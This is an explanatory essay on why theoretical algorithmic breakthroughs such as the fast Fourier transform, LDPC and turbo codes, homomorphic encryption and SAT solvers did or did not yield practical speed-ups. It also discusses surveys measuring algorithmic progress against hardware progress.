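AlphaEvolve's more valuable contribution to matrix multiplication was a faster implementation of the standard method, rather than a new formula. Google trains its Gemini models with a program that applies this method one tile at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip's memory, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve's rules made the program 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The new version does the same number of multiplications but spends less time waiting for data.

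Judging from the two percentages, this program took only about 5 per cent of the training time. If one level of Strassen's method had made the program 1.11 times as fast, as in the best V100 result, training would have been about half a per cent shorter.

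## Which theoretical breakthroughs did pay off, and how fast?

The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, cuts the work of computing a Fourier transform about fiftyfold on a record of a thousand measurements. People were asking for copies of the program before the paper came out. Theorems about error-correcting codes and encryption are also now used in ordinary phones, though some took decades to get there. Fast matrix multiplication has helped less, rarely saving a program more than a fifth of its time.

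### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes a series of measurements, such as ground movement during an earthquake, and finds how strong each frequency is. Calculating it directly takes N² operations, because each of the N frequencies needs a sum over all N measurements. Cooley and Tukey's method, in *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*, takes fewer than 2N log₂ N operations, where one operation is a multiplication and an addition of complex numbers.

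The saving comes from reusing partial sums. For four measurements a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with i for the square root of −1, the transform is

X₀ = (a₀ + a₂) + (a₁ + a₃)

X₁ = (a₀ − a₂) + i(a₁ − a₃)

X₂ = (a₀ + a₂) − (a₁ + a₃)

X₃ = (a₀ − a₂) − i(a₁ − a₃).

Every bracket appears twice, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it. The brackets are small Fourier transforms, one pair for the even-numbered measurements and one for the odd-numbered ones. A longer series can be split the same way repeatedly, so doubling its length slightly more than doubles the work instead of quadrupling it.

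| Measurements | Direct method | Cooley and Tukey's bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 48 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 20,480 | 51 |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 213,000 | 315 |
| 524,288 | 275 billion | 20 million | 13,800 |

By this count, the crossover size is four. Cooley and Tukey reported that their program transformed 8,192 points in about eight seconds on an IBM 7094, a leading scientific computer of the day. At the same speed per operation, the direct method would have taken about 40 minutes.

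Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, gives the physicist Richard Garwin most of the credit for the algorithm's quick adoption. In 1963 Garwin was sitting beside Tukey at a meeting of President Kennedy's scientific advisers when Tukey showed that if N = ab, a transform needs only N(a + b) operations, which for N = 1,000 = 25 × 40 is 65,000 instead of a million. Garwin took his notes to IBM's computing centre and asked Cooley for a program, saying he wanted to study the spins in a crystal of helium-3. Cooley learned later that Garwin cared far more about detecting Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records, which would make it easier to agree a test ban. Cooley didn't see why the method mattered and gave it less priority than his own research until Garwin began telephoning him and his manager.

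Garwin then publicized the program through his many contacts. IBM considered a patent but decided to put the method in the public domain by publishing it quickly. A colleague of Cooley's tried it on 2,048 samples from an earthquake and found it as fast as promised and much more accurate than the usual methods, because fewer operations mean fewer rounding errors. IBM reported this in full-page advertisements in *Scientific American*. Workshops on the algorithm in 1967 and 1968 each drew about a hundred people, including heart surgeons, geologists and oceanographers. One participant, Janine Connes, had records of 512,000 points from an astronomical instrument, too many for any computer's fast memory. Using a program written for her as a result of the workshop, she calculated the infrared spectra of the planets, which were published as an atlas in 1969.

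The 1965 paper came at a lucky time, because analogue-to-digital converters had just begun to turn voltages into numbers several hundred thousand times a second, giving engineers far more data than they could process. Oppenheim (2012), in *Algorithm Kings*, calls the paper the "big bang" of digital signal processing. He may be biased, as one of the field's founders, but Cooley's account of who came to the workshops and what they did there supports his claim.

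However, the algorithm was new only to the people who adopted it in 1965. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote down its essentials in the nineteenth century, in Latin, and several others had published versions since. In 1942 Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos reported that their method took 10 minutes by hand for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64. A method whose work quadruples with each doubling would have needed 640 minutes. They remarked that one could apply the halving step "twice or three times", but never took it further. Their paper appeared in a journal few numerical analysts read. Philip Rudnick of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography found it and programmed the method, but published nothing about it at the time because he only wanted to analyse his own data. He wrote to Cooley about it shortly after the 1965 paper came out, and published improvements to the algorithm in 1966. Garwin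 made this failure to pass on useful ideas the main point of his keynote address to the Arden House workshop.

So the delay was about two years from Cooley and Tukey's paper, 25 from Danielson and Lanczos's, and more than a century from Gauss's. The method could save a few hours of desk work in 1942, but by 1965 some calculations were feasible only with it.

### Shannon's random codes

Radio links and telephone lines distort some of the bits they carry. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired by adding redundant bits, provided that the transmission rate stays below a limit he called the channel's capacity. For a channel of bandwidth W with signal power P and noise power N, the capacity in bits per second is

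C = W log₂(1 + P/N).

Shannon's limit for a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times as strong as the noise is about 29,900 bits a second. According to MIT News, modems went from 9,600 to 14,400 bits a second in the early 1980s, and practical systems of the time may have reached only half of Shannon's limit.

Shannon's proof uses codes chosen at random. Suppose the noise flips 11 per cent of the bits, which makes the capacity one message bit for every two bits sent. To be safe, we put only 300 message bits into each block of 1,000. We give each of the 2^300 possible messages a random 1,000-bit codeword. The noise flips about 110 bits of a block and almost never more than 150, so the receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received block in at most 150 places.

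Of the 2^1000 possible strings, fewer than 2^610 are that close to the received block, so a random codeword is among them with a probability below 2^−390. Even with 2^300 codewords, the chance that any wrong one is close enough to cause confusion is below 2^−90. Since random codes are this good on average, at least one must be. With longer blocks, the same argument works at any rate below capacity.

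But the receiver would have to search through 2^300 codewords, or about 10^90, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The decoding method that came with Shannon's theorem was therefore as impractical as any galactic algorithm on Lipton's list. The theorem still gave engineers a target, and they spent the next 45 years looking for codes that came near it and could be decoded in practice. Guizzo (2004) reports in *Closing In on the Perfect Code* that by the late 1970s some had concluded that finding such codes was hopeless.

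### Gallager's codes

Robert Gallager designed such codes in his doctoral thesis at MIT in 1960, starting with the decoder. His codes, now known as low-density parity-check codes, consist of many small rules, each requiring a few of the bits to add up to an even number. Because each bit appears in only a few rules, the decoder can work on the rules one at a time and pass the results between them.

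Suppose one rule covers bits 1, 2 and 4. From the strength of the received signal, the decoder thinks that bit 2 is 0 with probability 0.9 and bit 4 with probability 0.8. Bit 1 must be 0 if the other two are equal, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The signal for bit 1 itself was weak and pointed the other way, giving 0 a probability of only 0.4. Combining the two gives

(0.4 × 0.74) / (0.4 × 0.74 + 0.6 × 0.26) ≈ 0.65,

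so the decoder now favours 0. A second rule that gave the same advice would raise this to 0.84. The decoder goes round all the rules repeatedly until every one of them holds. Evidence that returns to the bit it came from is a danger, because the decoder would count it twice. David Forney, a coding theorist at MIT, compares this to hearing a rumour again from the people one told it to. Gallager chose his rules so that such loops would be long.

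MacKay and Neal (1996) estimated in *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* that decoding Gallager's codes takes about 800 multiplications per bit, regardless of block length. This was a large improvement over searching through a random code, which takes exponentially more work as the block gets longer. Yet almost everyone had ignored Gallager's codes for more than thirty years.

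Forney told Guizzo that the codes were "clearly far too complicated for the technology of the time". MacKay and Neal ended their paper with the opposite claim, that people could have decoded them 35 years earlier. A rough check supports Forney on their use in communication. Judging from Cooley and Tukey's running times, an IBM 7094 could do around 100,000 multiplications a second in a real program, enough to decode something like a hundred bits a second. A modem of the early 1980s would have delivered bits about a hundred times faster, and nobody would have dedicated a mainframe to a phone line. MacKay and Neal are right that someone could have run experiments, and Gallager ran some, with promising results.

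The codes stayed forgotten through the 1980s, even though hardware had become thousands of times cheaper. MacKay and Neal suggest, citing Gallager, that people assumed concatenation, which applies one conventional code on top of another, was better in practice. Gallager also had doubts. He told MIT News that he had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were but suspected that they might not be good, and he spent a long time trying to settle the question. He could prove that more complicated versions would reach capacity, but he thought that nobody would ever decode them.

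### Turbo codes

Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, electronics engineers in Brittany, came to the problem from outside coding theory. They were surprised that digital receivers didn't use feedback, which is routine in amplifiers, and in 1991 they simulated a decoder that did. They presented the method at a conference in Geneva in 1993 as "turbo codes", after the way a turbocharger reuses an engine's exhaust.

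The sender passes the message through two simple encoders, each of which adds its own check bits. The second encoder gets the message in scrambled order. The receiver has two matching decoders. One estimates how likely each bit is to be 1 and passes on only the information from its own check bits. The other uses this to improve its own estimates and passes back the same kind of information. Because of the scrambling, a burst of noise that one decoder can't correct reaches the other as a few scattered errors. Guizzo quotes Berrou's comparison with a crossword, where solving the rows helps to solve the columns.

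Engineers measure the distance from Shannon's limit in decibels of extra power. According to Guizzo, the best earlier codes were about 3.5 decibels away and needed 2.2 times the minimum power. Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, got to within 0.7 decibels, or 1.17 times the minimum, with one error in 100,000 bits. Guizzo gives 0.5 decibels for the same result, but the paper's figure is safer. Nearly halving the power a transmitter needs is a large gain for satellites and battery-powered phones, and no later code could improve on it by more than the remaining 0.7 decibels.

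The test simulated 128 blocks of 65,536 bits each, about eight million bits in all, with 18 rounds of decoding. One would expect some 80 errors in that many bits, enough for a fair estimate. Many experts still assumed that the two had made a mistake, and some didn't bother to read the paper. Muriel Médard of MIT recalls that people "almost laughed them out of the room". *Turbo Codes for Deep-Space Communications* (Divsalar and Pollara, 1995) recorded the sceptics' one good complaint, that the original paper left out details others needed to reproduce the results. Researchers had said the same about Karmarkar, and waited five years for AT&T's figures. But anyone with a computer could simulate a turbo code, and less than two years after the conference Divsalar and Pollara, who worked on NASA's deep-space communications, confirmed the claim and published a complete description.

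Turbo codes took longer to reach products. In September 2003, the European Space Agency launched SMART-1, the first space probe to use them. By early 2004, third-generation phones in Japan were using them for pictures, video and mail. Voice calls kept an older type of code because turbo codes' repeated rounds of decoding caused too much delay. TU Berlin's *Turbo Codes* lists the codes in both the third- and fourth-generation mobile standards. Turbo codes took about a decade to go from publication to mass use, which is slow, but faster than Gallager's codes.

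Berrou and Glavieux found turbo codes largely by trial and error and could not explain formally why they worked so well. The value of the result was clear from Shannon's theory, which showed how little room for improvement remained. But some experts had also concluded from the theory that the remaining gap to Shannon's limit could not be closed in practice. Berrou liked to say that he succeeded because he didn't know the task was impossible, which may be an exaggeration but is partly right.

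### The revival of Gallager's codes

The success of turbo codes led researchers to look for an explanation and for other codes that could be decoded the same way. David MacKay and Radford Neal reinvented Gallager's codes and his decoding method while working on a related design, then discovered that he had published them in 1962. In simulations, their versions came almost as close to Shannon's limit as the original turbo code. The decoder also detected every decoding error in those simulations, which would let a receiver request the block again.

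Later versions of Gallager's low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes overtook turbo codes as people found better ways of choosing the parity-check rules. Guizzo reports that by 2004 Gallager's patents had expired, while France Télécom was still collecting fees on turbo codes. Richardson and Urbanke (2003), in *The renaissance of Gallager's low-density parity-check codes*, already described LDPC codes as one of the most intensely studied areas of coding. By 2010 they were in wireless standards and in chips for commercial phones. Lynskey's online teaching page, *LDPC Codes*, lists Wi-Fi, 5G, satellite television and Ethernet among the standards that use them now.

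The delay was therefore more than forty years counting from the thesis, but only ten or fifteen counting from when people looked at the codes again. CPLEX 6.5 had gained its speed in much the same way, from ideas that had been in print for decades.

### Computing on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but a server has to decrypt the data before processing it. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a server could compute on data without decrypting it. For three decades nobody knew whether this was possible for every computation. In 2009 Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, gave the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any computation to be done on encrypted data.

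A simpler scheme that he and three colleagues published the next year shows the idea. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, take a random multiple of 101, add a small even number as noise, and add the bit. To decrypt, divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd or even. Two encryptions of 1 might be

7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714 and 4 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 409.

Someone without the key can multiply these to get 292,026. Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1 = 1 × 1. The sum, 1,123, leaves 12, which is even, and so it decrypts to 0, the last binary digit of 1 + 1. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications of bits, so this looks like a complete solution. (Real keys have to be enormously longer to be secure.)

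Noise grows with each multiplication. The remainders of 7 and 5 became 35 after one multiplication. Multiplying by 409 again gives 35 × 5 = 175, which is larger than 101, so the remainder is 74 and the answer is 0 instead of 1. Gentry's main idea, bootstrapping, removes the accumulated noise without revealing the data. Decryption is itself a computation, so the server can do it under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, with noise only from the decryption step. If the scheme can tolerate that noise and one more operation, the server can keep computing indefinitely.

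Gentry's scheme required a lot of computation and memory. In October 2010 a reader of *Galactic Algorithms* suggested it as a good example of the type, but Jonathan Katz, a cryptographer, objected that someone had already implemented it. The following year Gentry and Shai Halevi reported that one bootstrapping operation took from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, depending on the size of the parameters, with public keys of up to 2.3 gigabytes.

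New schemes brought the time down much faster than new computers could have. By 2020 one of them, TFHE, took 13 milliseconds on a single processor core to carry out a logical operation on encrypted bits and refresh the result. In 2025 the French company Zama reported slightly less than a millisecond on graphics processors. That is about 30,000 times faster than Gentry and Halevi's shortest time, although the hardware, schemes and security levels all differ. A processor does the same operation on unencrypted bits in less than a nanosecond, so working on encrypted bits is still about a million times slower.

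The first large deployments avoid most of that computation by handling easy tasks. Since 2024, iPhones have used homomorphic encryption to look up unknown callers and identify landmarks in photographs without showing the query to the server. These tasks need so few multiplications in a row that the noise never grows too large, so Apple can leave out bootstrapping. In December 2025 Zama opened a network that uses bootstrapping to hide payment amounts on the Ethereum blockchain. About 15 years after the theorem, the success is still partial, because nobody yet runs ordinary software this way.

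### What made the difference

The table compares the four cases from the publication that started each one.

| | Fast Fourier transform | Turbo codes | Gallager's codes | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1965 | 1993 | 1962 | 2009 |
| Wide use | by 1967, in research | by 2004 | 2000s | 2024, for narrow tasks |
| Did the gain show at ordinary sizes? | yes, above four points | yes | yes, but few people checked | a new ability, at a very high cost |
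| Was there a good rival? | no | codes using twice the power | concatenated codes | decrypting first and trusting the server |
| Did hardware have to catch up? | no | slightly | yes | partly |
| Which version did people adopt? | essentially the original | shorter blocks | improved successors | later schemes |

The fast Fourier transform was easy to adopt. It computed the same transform as the direct method, but faster and more accurately, so a user could replace one subroutine and leave the rest of the program alone. Turbo codes had a smaller but still valuable advantage over their rivals. However, a phone can't use a new code unless the network does too, so turbo codes had to wait for the next generation of standards and chips, a delay that had little to do with mathematics.

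Hardware mattered most for Gallager's codes, but it explains only the first part of their delay. The rest came about because people believed the existing codes were good enough, and no one like Garwin argued otherwise. For homomorphic encryption, the algorithms had to improve much more than the machines. Gentry's first scheme did what Lipton hoped galactic algorithms would do, since it showed that something was possible and others then made it more efficient. Similarly, people now use the successors of Karmarkar's projective method.

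These four breakthroughs were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate the odds that a new theorem will pay off. A list of failures might share many of the same features. Plenty of algorithms, for example, still need better hardware to be practical. The list also depends on when it is drawn up. In 1990, Gallager's codes would have looked like a thirty-year-old failure. Some algorithms that nobody runs today may also prove useful later, but we can't estimate how many from one case.

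Fame also distorts the dates. Histories of the fast Fourier transform usually start in 1965 because the version published that year caught on. This makes the delay between discovery and use look short, and people who published the method earlier, without effect, appear only as precursors. Estimating how often a better algorithm makes a practical difference requires a list of improvements chosen without regard to fame.

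## How often do better running-time bounds bring large practical gains?

Sherry and Thompson compiled a list of algorithmic improvements from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, chosen without regard to fame, but they recorded proved bounds rather than measured running times. By their estimate, 30 to 43 per cent of textbook problems gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware on inputs of a million to a billion items, while nearly half gained almost nothing. Researchers who timed real programs covered far fewer problems, and their results depend heavily on which problems they picked and how long they let each program run.

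### A survey of textbook problems

The President's Council of Advisors had used a 43,000-fold speed-up on one production-planning model as evidence of progress in many areas. Sherry and Thompson responded to claims like this by studying a broader sample. They took the eleven subjects that came up most often in courses at 20 leading universities, including cryptography and bioinformatics, and chose one textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families and kept the families discussed in a textbook and at least one research paper, which left 113 families with about eight algorithms each. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered its family's worst-case asymptotic running time, which happened 1.44 times per family on average.

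To turn bounds into speed-ups, they fixed an input size n and calculated

speed-up = (steps of the first algorithm at n) / (steps of the best algorithm at n).

If the first algorithm is t years old, the annual rate of improvement is the speed-up to the power 1/t, minus 1.

One family of algorithms finds the run of neighbouring numbers in a list with the largest total. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the best run is 4, −1, 2, with a total of 5. The table shows how long each method would take on a million numbers at a billion steps a second, ignoring constant factors.

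| Method | Growth in steps | Time for a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force, 1977 | n^3 | 32 years |
| Grenander, soon afterwards | n^2 | 17 minutes |
| Shamos, 1978 | n log n | 0.02 seconds |
| Kadane, 1982 | n | 0.001 seconds |

The last method is 10^12 times faster than the first. This is an average improvement of 93 per cent a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, although the whole gain came in the first five years. An annual rate makes it easy to compare algorithms with hardware, but it doesn't show whether progress came in jumps.

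Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with a standard processor benchmark. An earlier draft of their study, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain from 1978 to 2017 at 50,000 times, or about 32 per cent a year.

| Input size | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
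| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family has improved faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items or more. But 14 per cent of families improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, because they went from exponential to polynomial time. These results don't depend much on how the families are defined. The draft had 128 families instead of 113, and its percentages differ from the published ones by at most two points.

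### What the speed-ups leave out

Even the transformative improvements may not have felt like jumps to users. Algorithms in one of these families find the fastest order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. Liu's *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021) gives the example of matrices A, B and C, of sizes 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4. Multiplying A by B first takes 432 multiplications in all, while multiplying B by C first takes 280. A chain of 20 matrices has about 1.8 billion possible orders, but a method from 1973 takes on the order of 20^3 = 8,000 steps. This is a large gain at an ordinary size, but it is measured against checking every order, which nobody would have done for a long chain. In many families the first algorithm is a similar brute-force method, so the speed-up can be far larger than any user's gain.

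The input sizes are also sometimes unrealistic. On a billion items, an improvement from n^3 to n^2 counts as a billionfold speed-up. But at a billion steps a second, the old method would take about 30 billion years and the new one would still take 32 years.

Sherry and Thompson guarded against the worst cases of this by counting a family's improvement from one exponential running time to another as zero, since both methods are too slow for large inputs. This is reasonable for a million items but too strict for small inputs. At n = 40 and a billion steps per second, going from 2^(2n) to 2^n steps would cut the time from 38 million years to 18 minutes.

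Leaving out constant factors can also make a speed-up look much too large. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the formula gives a 76-fold speed-up over the textbook method with the best exponent known in 2021, about 2.373. In practice the gain is rarely above 20 per cent. Sherry and Thompson found that constants seldom grow much, but they name matrix multiplication as an exception. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by an average of 28 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the papers in their collection reported the number of steps, so they reconstructed most counts from outlines of the algorithms. For example, they count a sorting method with four loops over n items as 4n steps.

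However, counting the steps in an outline doesn't measure running time. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, a later survey from the same MIT group, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) still ignore constants and cite the 2021 check as justification. None of the group's surveys described here measures how many people adopted the improved algorithms.

### Memory, limits and approximate answers

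In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the memory that algorithms need beyond their input and output. In nearly 80 per cent of 118 families, this requirement has not improved asymptotically since the first algorithm. In 17 per cent, users have to choose between the best time bound and the best memory bound. Only 14 per cent of the original papers analysed memory, so an algorithm with a better time bound may need extra memory that its discoverers never calculated. This extra memory use is becoming more important, because access to main memory has sped up by only about 3 per cent a year since 2000.

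Liu investigated why improvements in bounds have become rarer. About a third of the existing families improved in the 1970s, but only 7 per cent did in the 2010s. She found that 64 per cent of the 113 families already have the best possible asymptotic running time, and another 15 per cent are close. For example, sorting n items by comparisons takes at least log₂ n! comparisons in the worst case, because there are n! possible orders and each comparison may rule out no more than half of those that remain. This limit grows as n log n, and existing methods match that growth. Some of the other limits depend on unproved conjectures, and Li and colleagues cite Liu's work for a lower share of optimal problems, around half. Either way, many of the families that stopped improving had little room left to improve except in their constants.

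Li and colleagues looked at problems where users can accept an approximate answer, which the 2021 survey had excluded. About a fifth of 118 problems gained significantly from approximation, and the gains were usually either negligible or enormous. Finding the shortest tour of one set of 85,900 stops took 136 CPU-years, even with analysis tailored to that set. Christofides's method, which guarantees a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. For someone who can accept such a tour, this is a much larger gain than any improvement in exact methods so far.

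### Grace's six domains

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied how well programs performed, not what theorists had proved about them. She wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted evidence about how quickly AI might improve. She called it a collection of "first glances" and gathered others' published results from competitions, rating lists, record tables and software companies.

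| Domain | Main sources | Progress | Part played by algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical satisfiability (SAT) | competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 | 5 to 15% a year | nearly all, on similar computers |
| Chess | rating lists | about 50 rating points a year | about half |
| Go | ratings and matches against people | about one handicap stone a year | about half |
| Factoring whole numbers | records | about 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
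| Physics simulations | a report promoting such simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
| Mixed-integer programming | tests by software companies | speed doubled each year | all, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | contests and published results | slowing gains in percentage accuracy | not separated |

(Chess and Go together make up one of the six domains. A lead of 50 rating points in chess means winning about 57 per cent of the points.)

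Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, and that most improvements were small enough for progress to look fairly smooth over a scale of years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence". Low confidence seems appropriate given how rough the data are.

Chess was the clearest exception to the smooth curves. After decades of steady progress, nearly all the gains between 2006 and 2013 seem to have come in one jump in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 appeared. One rating list switched to faster computers at the same time, but two others showed a jump without any change of hardware. But the lists are not very reliable. On one, all the leading programs lost about 200 points at once in 2012, probably because its managers had changed their method. In mixed-integer programming, Grace found that some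 software releases brought more than five times as much progress as others.

SAT solving had the most dramatic jumps in speed. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, and engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected solving times for a few problems from 1994 to 2001. The best solver of 1994 failed to finish one of them in 3,000 seconds, but the best of 1996 took 0.21 seconds. No solver could finish another of the problems until 1998, and by 2001 it took 2.9 seconds. However, he chose these problems to illustrate fast progress, and Grace couldn't tell which computers he had used.

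Her own analysis of the SAT competitions could not show jumps like these, because her averages excluded problems that had timed out. On the remaining industrial and handcrafted problems, the best time fell by an average of 35 per cent in two years, or 19 per cent a year. This is above the range of 5 to 15 per cent in her summary, and her tables for randomly generated problems give 12 to 29 per cent. Some problems took almost no time two years later, others took as long as before, and a few took longer. Times fell by 24 per cent a year for problems that had needed more than 100 seconds, compared with 9 per cent for those that had needed less than one second.

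Grace warned that her domains were not a random sample. People write about progress when it is unusually fast, and the physics figures came from a report written to seek support. She trusted competitions more than surveys made afterwards, because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results. Even in competitions, developers may improve what is easy to measure and neglect other qualities that users want.

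The size of this bias is hard to estimate, but one comparison is consistent with her warning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews estimates for several domains and finds that progress often doubles effective computing power every one or two years. Sherry and Thompson's median family improved by 15 per cent a year on inputs of a million items, which is a doubling about every five years. The two figures measure different things, so selection may not explain all of the difference.

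### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers

Grace suggested that someone should run old programs on modern computers to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, and also ran new programs on an old computer. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

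| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the three new solvers | 94 | 191 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. But if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group succeeds, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, with a slight advantage for algorithms.

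The averages also show why it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. Replacing only the computer added 27 solved problems and replacing only the solvers added 41, but replacing both added 138. Suppose a problem must run a thousand times faster to finish within 15 minutes, and better hardware and better software each make it a hundred times faster. It finishes in time only with both, which together make it ten thousand times faster.

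Some solvers gained far more from better hardware than others. Twenty years of hardware improvements raised the number of problems solved by Grasp, the oldest solver, only from 73 to 76, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won the main SAT contest of 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines. A comparison using only Grasp and Glucose, the best new solver on the old computer, would have made hardware look almost irrelevant.

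Their choice of problems also affected the result, probably in favour of new software on the old computer. They rejected one early collection because a modern solver solved almost every problem in it in less than a second, and they avoided many recent competition problems that were too large for the old computer. The memory limit also limited the newer computer, although doubling it made little difference to the solvers they tried.

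To compare ideas while minimizing the effect of programming skill, they also ran solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his version of a method from the early 1960s, which guesses values and goes back when it reaches a contradiction, solved 4 problems. His version of a method from the 1990s, which also works out which guesses caused each contradiction and adds a rule against repeating them, solved 98. For example, if making x true and y false always fails, the solver adds the condition that x must be false or y true. Using a separate program to simplify the problems beforehand raised the older method's total from 4 to 45.

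### How the measure changes the result

This is a large practical gain, but it would count as no improvement under Sherry and Thompson's rule, because both methods can take exponential time. Three ways of measuring progress on SAT therefore give very different results.

| Measure | Progress on SAT |
|---|---|
| Proved worst-case bound | none by Sherry and Thompson's rule |
| Running time on problems that were already solvable | 19% less a year between 2007 and 2011 |
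| Problems solved in 15 minutes on a 2019 computer | from 80 to 191 out of 200 with newer solvers |

Averaging across problems makes progress look smoother. Suppose a test set has 100 problems, and each becomes a thousand times faster to solve in a single leap. If ten problems make this leap every year, the geometric mean speed-up is 1,000^(10/100), or about 2, each year. The average speed would roughly double every year for ten years, although no problem improved gradually. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) partly attributes the smooth progress in Bixby's solver tests to this kind of averaging.

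Individual users can therefore see sudden gains even when the average improves smoothly. But a large jump on most of the problems at once would show up in the average, as it did for CPLEX 6.5.

The measured speed-up also depends on the type of average. If one problem's time falls from 100 seconds to 1 and another's stays at 100, the total time is roughly halved, and Grace's method gives almost the same result, but the geometric mean shows a tenfold speed-up. Grace's method measures each problem's time relative to its time in the first year, so that all problems start with equal weight and a few slow ones don't dominate the total. However, she points out that it underestimates progress because it gives too much weight to problems that solvers happened to finish unusually quickly that year.

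Counting solved problems avoids these choices but makes the result depend on the time limit. With a limit of 900 seconds, cutting a problem's running time from 1,000 seconds to 800 adds one to the count, while cutting it from a million seconds to 1,000 adds nothing. Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty with mixed-integer programs, where a longer limit raised the measured speed-up about ninefold.

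The age of the test problems also matters. Biere (2023) wanted to rebut a claim that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough for almost two decades, so he and his collaborators ran 24 competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same hardware, using problem sets from six different years. Biere's chart for the 2022 problems lists the solvers almost in order of age, with the newest at the top. For the 2002 problems, the chart in *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) puts a 2011 solver above winners from 2014, 2015 and 2016. If the charts rank solvers by the number of problems solved, as they appear to, progress looks much steadier on recent problems than on old ones.

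## Why do theoretical leaps so often fail to become jumps in capability?

Many algorithms with better worst-case bounds never led to a faster program, and SAT solvers became much faster without a better bound. Seven causes recur in the failures, and most failures had more than one. Any of the seven can sound convincing in hindsight, so it helps to look for both a case that each cause explains and a case that it doesn't.

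### Constant factors and crossover sizes

Enormous constants are enough to explain why nobody uses Harvey and van der Hoeven's method of multiplying whole numbers, since their proof applies only to numbers too long to store. The AKS primality test is little used partly because of its constants, but also because the running time of its deterministic version grows faster than that of elliptic curve proving (ECPP).

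Constants can also fall after the first paper. In a reply to a comment on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak called AKS and Craig Gentry's encryption scheme amazing breakthroughs but not the best algorithms for their problems. He expects to find the best algorithm in the last paper on a subject, not the first. Later encryption schemes are far faster than Gentry's, but no published version of AKS is as fast as ECPP.

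When two exponents differ only slightly, even a modest cut in the new method's constant factor lowers the crossover size enormously. However, a small difference in exponents also means that the speedup grows slowly past the crossover. On inputs ten times the crossover size, a method whose exponent is lower by 1 is ten times faster, but one whose exponent is lower by 0.1 is only 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times faster.

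### Worst cases that real inputs avoid

The ellipsoid method's better worst-case bound did not help users of the simplex method, because they almost never ran into the slow cases it ruled out. Rare slow cases cannot explain the modest gains from Strassen's matrix multiplication, because for both his method and the textbook one, the number of operations depends only on the size of the matrices.

For decades nobody could explain why real linear programs don't trigger the simplex method's worst case. In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists proved that the method takes few steps on average on random linear programs, but real ones have a structure that random ones lack.

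Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a better answer in 2001, although they had set out to improve the simplex method. They had spent three years trying when Spielman realised that their work was wrong, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Simplex Solution* (2003).

In smoothed analysis, the approach they developed instead, an opponent picks the worst possible input, and random noise then slightly changes every number in it. The smoothed complexity is the expected running time against the opponent's best choice:

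max over x of E[T(x + σg)].

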